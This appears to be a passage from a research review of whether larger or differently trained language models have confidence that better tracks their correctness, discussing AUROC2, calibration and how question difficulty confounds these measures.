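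A newer model's confidence can be more sensitive to whether its answers are right, and not only because it makes fewer mistakes. Between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC2 rose from 0.708 to 0.798. On questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong with high confidence and Opus 4.5 also got wrong, average confidence fell by 8 points. But Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes or training recipes, so we can't attribute the improvement to either.

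The claim about training objectives cites neither the battery nor this atlas, but the one of seven leading models, which Cacioli lists as a preprint called "Model scale is dissociable from metacognitive monitoring quality", without a link or identifier. No paper with that title seems to be publicly available, so readers can't check its results. (It is a different work from Cacioli's study of seven small models.)

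Cacioli reports that all seven leading models failed a validity screen for stated confidence, but as with the small models, failing the screen is weak evidence about their sensitivity. When Cacioli applied a revised screen to the 33 models, 24 failed if the line between high and low confidence was set at 50%, but 28 or 29 passed if it was set between 90% and 95%.

### Evidence that larger models do better

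Liu and colleagues report a positive association between model size and metacognitive ability, but they base it on models with fewer than nine billion parameters and on large commercial models of undisclosed size, so it leaves out mid-sized models.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) fill part of that gap in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, including Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that Alibaba trained under similar conditions. The larger Qwen3 models had higher AUROC2 and lower calibration error, for both token probabilities and stated percentages. The two smallest were often close to guessing, but the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive, and the gains levelled off at larger sizes. That levelling off may be why size seems to matter so little among the mostly larger models in the battery.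 It doesn't explain Gemma 3, whose stated confidence is still poor at 27 billion parameters.

The trend partly reversed when Tao and colleagues used a second model to judge confidence from hedging words such as "probably". Small models often failed to follow the instructions, the judge rated their malformed replies as uncertain, and many of those replies were wrong. The judge's ratings therefore separated right from wrong answers even though the small models had not expressed any doubt.

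Other studies find that AUROC2 tends to rise with model size, but not consistently. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which derives confidence from signs of hedging and checking in a model's reasoning, reports an AUROC2 of 0.775 for Qwen3-4B and 0.841 for gpt-oss-120B, although those models come from different companies. On questions about medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports that AUROC2 for the best readout rose with size from 0.657 to 0.720 in the Qwen family but fell slightly in Google's MedGemma family.

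Some of the evidence that size matters comes from measures that can improve just because a model is more accurate. *BAS* (2026) compares twelve models and finds that the larger and more accurate ones tend to have more reliable confidence, judged partly by calibration error. But if a small and a large model both state 95% confidence in every answer, the large one can have a lower calibration error because it is right more often, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC2 is 0.5 for both).

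*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, also finds that confidence is better in larger models, but argues that scale alone doesn't determine calibration. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, whose good calibration it attributes to reinforcement learning rather than a massive parameter count. R1 is an odd example, since it has 671 billion parameters.

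### How the mix of questions changes AUROC2

AUROC2 can also change with model size even when the ability to detect errors doesn't. Suppose three models take the same 200-question exam. Each assigns 95% confidence to its answers on questions that are easy for it, where it is right 95% of the time, and 60% on questions that are hard for it, where it is right half the time. Within each group, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The models differ only in how many questions are easy for them: 20 for the small model, 100 for the medium one and 180 for the large one.

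| Model | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 19 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 0.78 |
| Large | 171 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.74 |

The medium model gives high confidence to 66% of its right answers (95 of 145) and 9% of its wrong ones (5 of 55), so its AUROC2 is 0.5 + (0.66 − 0.09)/2, or 0.78. Across the three models AUROC2 rises and then falls, although none is better than another at detecting errors among questions of the same difficulty. If each model withdrew its answers to hard questions, the withdraw delta would also rise and then fall, from 16 to 56 to 47 points. These shifts weaken both the evidence that size helps and the evidence that it doesn't. According to Rahnev (2024), a good measure of metacognition should stay the same when a task gets easier or harder.

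Trial difficulty can account for most of a high AUROC2. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for two perceptual tasks, one on contrast differences and one on shape categories. Stimulus strength, which determines how hard a trial is, predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.952 on the first task and 0.908 on the second. Adding the model's token-based confidence raised these figures only to 0.970 and 0.922.

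The battery may show the same effect. GPT-5.4 nano's delta is 5.1 points when averaged over the five tasks but 10.5 when their questions are pooled. Pooling raises the delta of a model that withdraws more answers on the harder tasks, though the tasks' unequal sizes could also contribute to the difference.

One way to control for difficulty is to use other models' accuracy on the same questions. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) finds that most of the variation in difficulty between kinds of visual task is shared across models. Even models trained to predict their own accuracy did not learn which kinds were hard for them in particular. Comparing model sizes after subtracting this shared difficulty would come much closer to testing self-knowledge.

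### Frontier models make few errors

Very accurate models are hard to compare on AUROC2 because calculating it requires wrong answers as well as right ones. Nazzal gave the medical cases described earlier to four more OpenAI models. AUROC2 was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for the original GPT-4.1-nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.644 for GPT-5-nano, so it didn't rise steadily with capability. GPT-5.5 answered every case correctly, so its AUROC2 couldn't be calculated. In the battery, half of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors on the 452 questions in the five tasks.

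A task that frontier models find hard avoids this problem, but their confidence may still be uninformative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a writer's age. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with correctness. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, so they tended to be more confident when wrong. The text may contain too few clues to the writer's age, in which case no model could have useful confidence. But these results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model's stated confidence is informative on every task.

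### Comparing models of the same size

Even if model size had no effect on the quality of confidence, differences between models could still come from data, architecture or readout rather than the training objective. Comparing models of the same size at least rules out size. Qwen3 Next 80B comes in an Instruct version and a Thinking version, which reasons before it answers. On MMLU, the Thinking version's stated percentages had the higher AUROC2 (0.745 against 0.637). When asked to keep or withdraw its answers in the battery, however, it kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers, and its delta was 3.0 points, compared with 21.5 for the Instruct version. The Thinking version's confidence was therefore better on one readout and worse on the other, although the two tests used different questions and 27 errors is a small sample.

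The pattern extends beyond Qwen. Across the 20 models in both of Cacioli's datasets, sensitivity in the battery had a rank correlation of −0.07 with AUROC2 on MMLU. If the two readouts are unrelated, "metacognitive readout quality" may not be a single property that either size or training could determine.

Tao and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Post-training improved AUROC2 and calibration at every size, unlike in the GPT-4 report, where calibration got worse. But post-training changes the data and the answer format as well as the objective. Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode further improved the quality of its confidence. That gain can't come from a different objective or size, because the same model supports both modes and just does more computation when reasoning.

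When a model is asked for its confidence can matter even more. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence on math problems before and after solving them. AUROC2 was 0.500 before and 0.791 after, a larger difference than that between any two model sizes in the same family in the first table.

The way a model's confidence is read out can limit what a change of training objective achieves. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how many different percentages models state when they solve math and coding problems. They calculated the effective number of levels as 1/Σp², where p is the share of reports at each value, so four equally common values count as four levels. The number stayed below ten for the base model and after each of three reinforcement learning methods, two of which rewarded accurate confidence. Fan and colleagues then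 trained a readout that compares the probabilities of two reserved tokens, and its values spread over the full range.

The reward experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B in the last section avoids these confounds, but it tested only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would have gained more from the better reward or needed it less.
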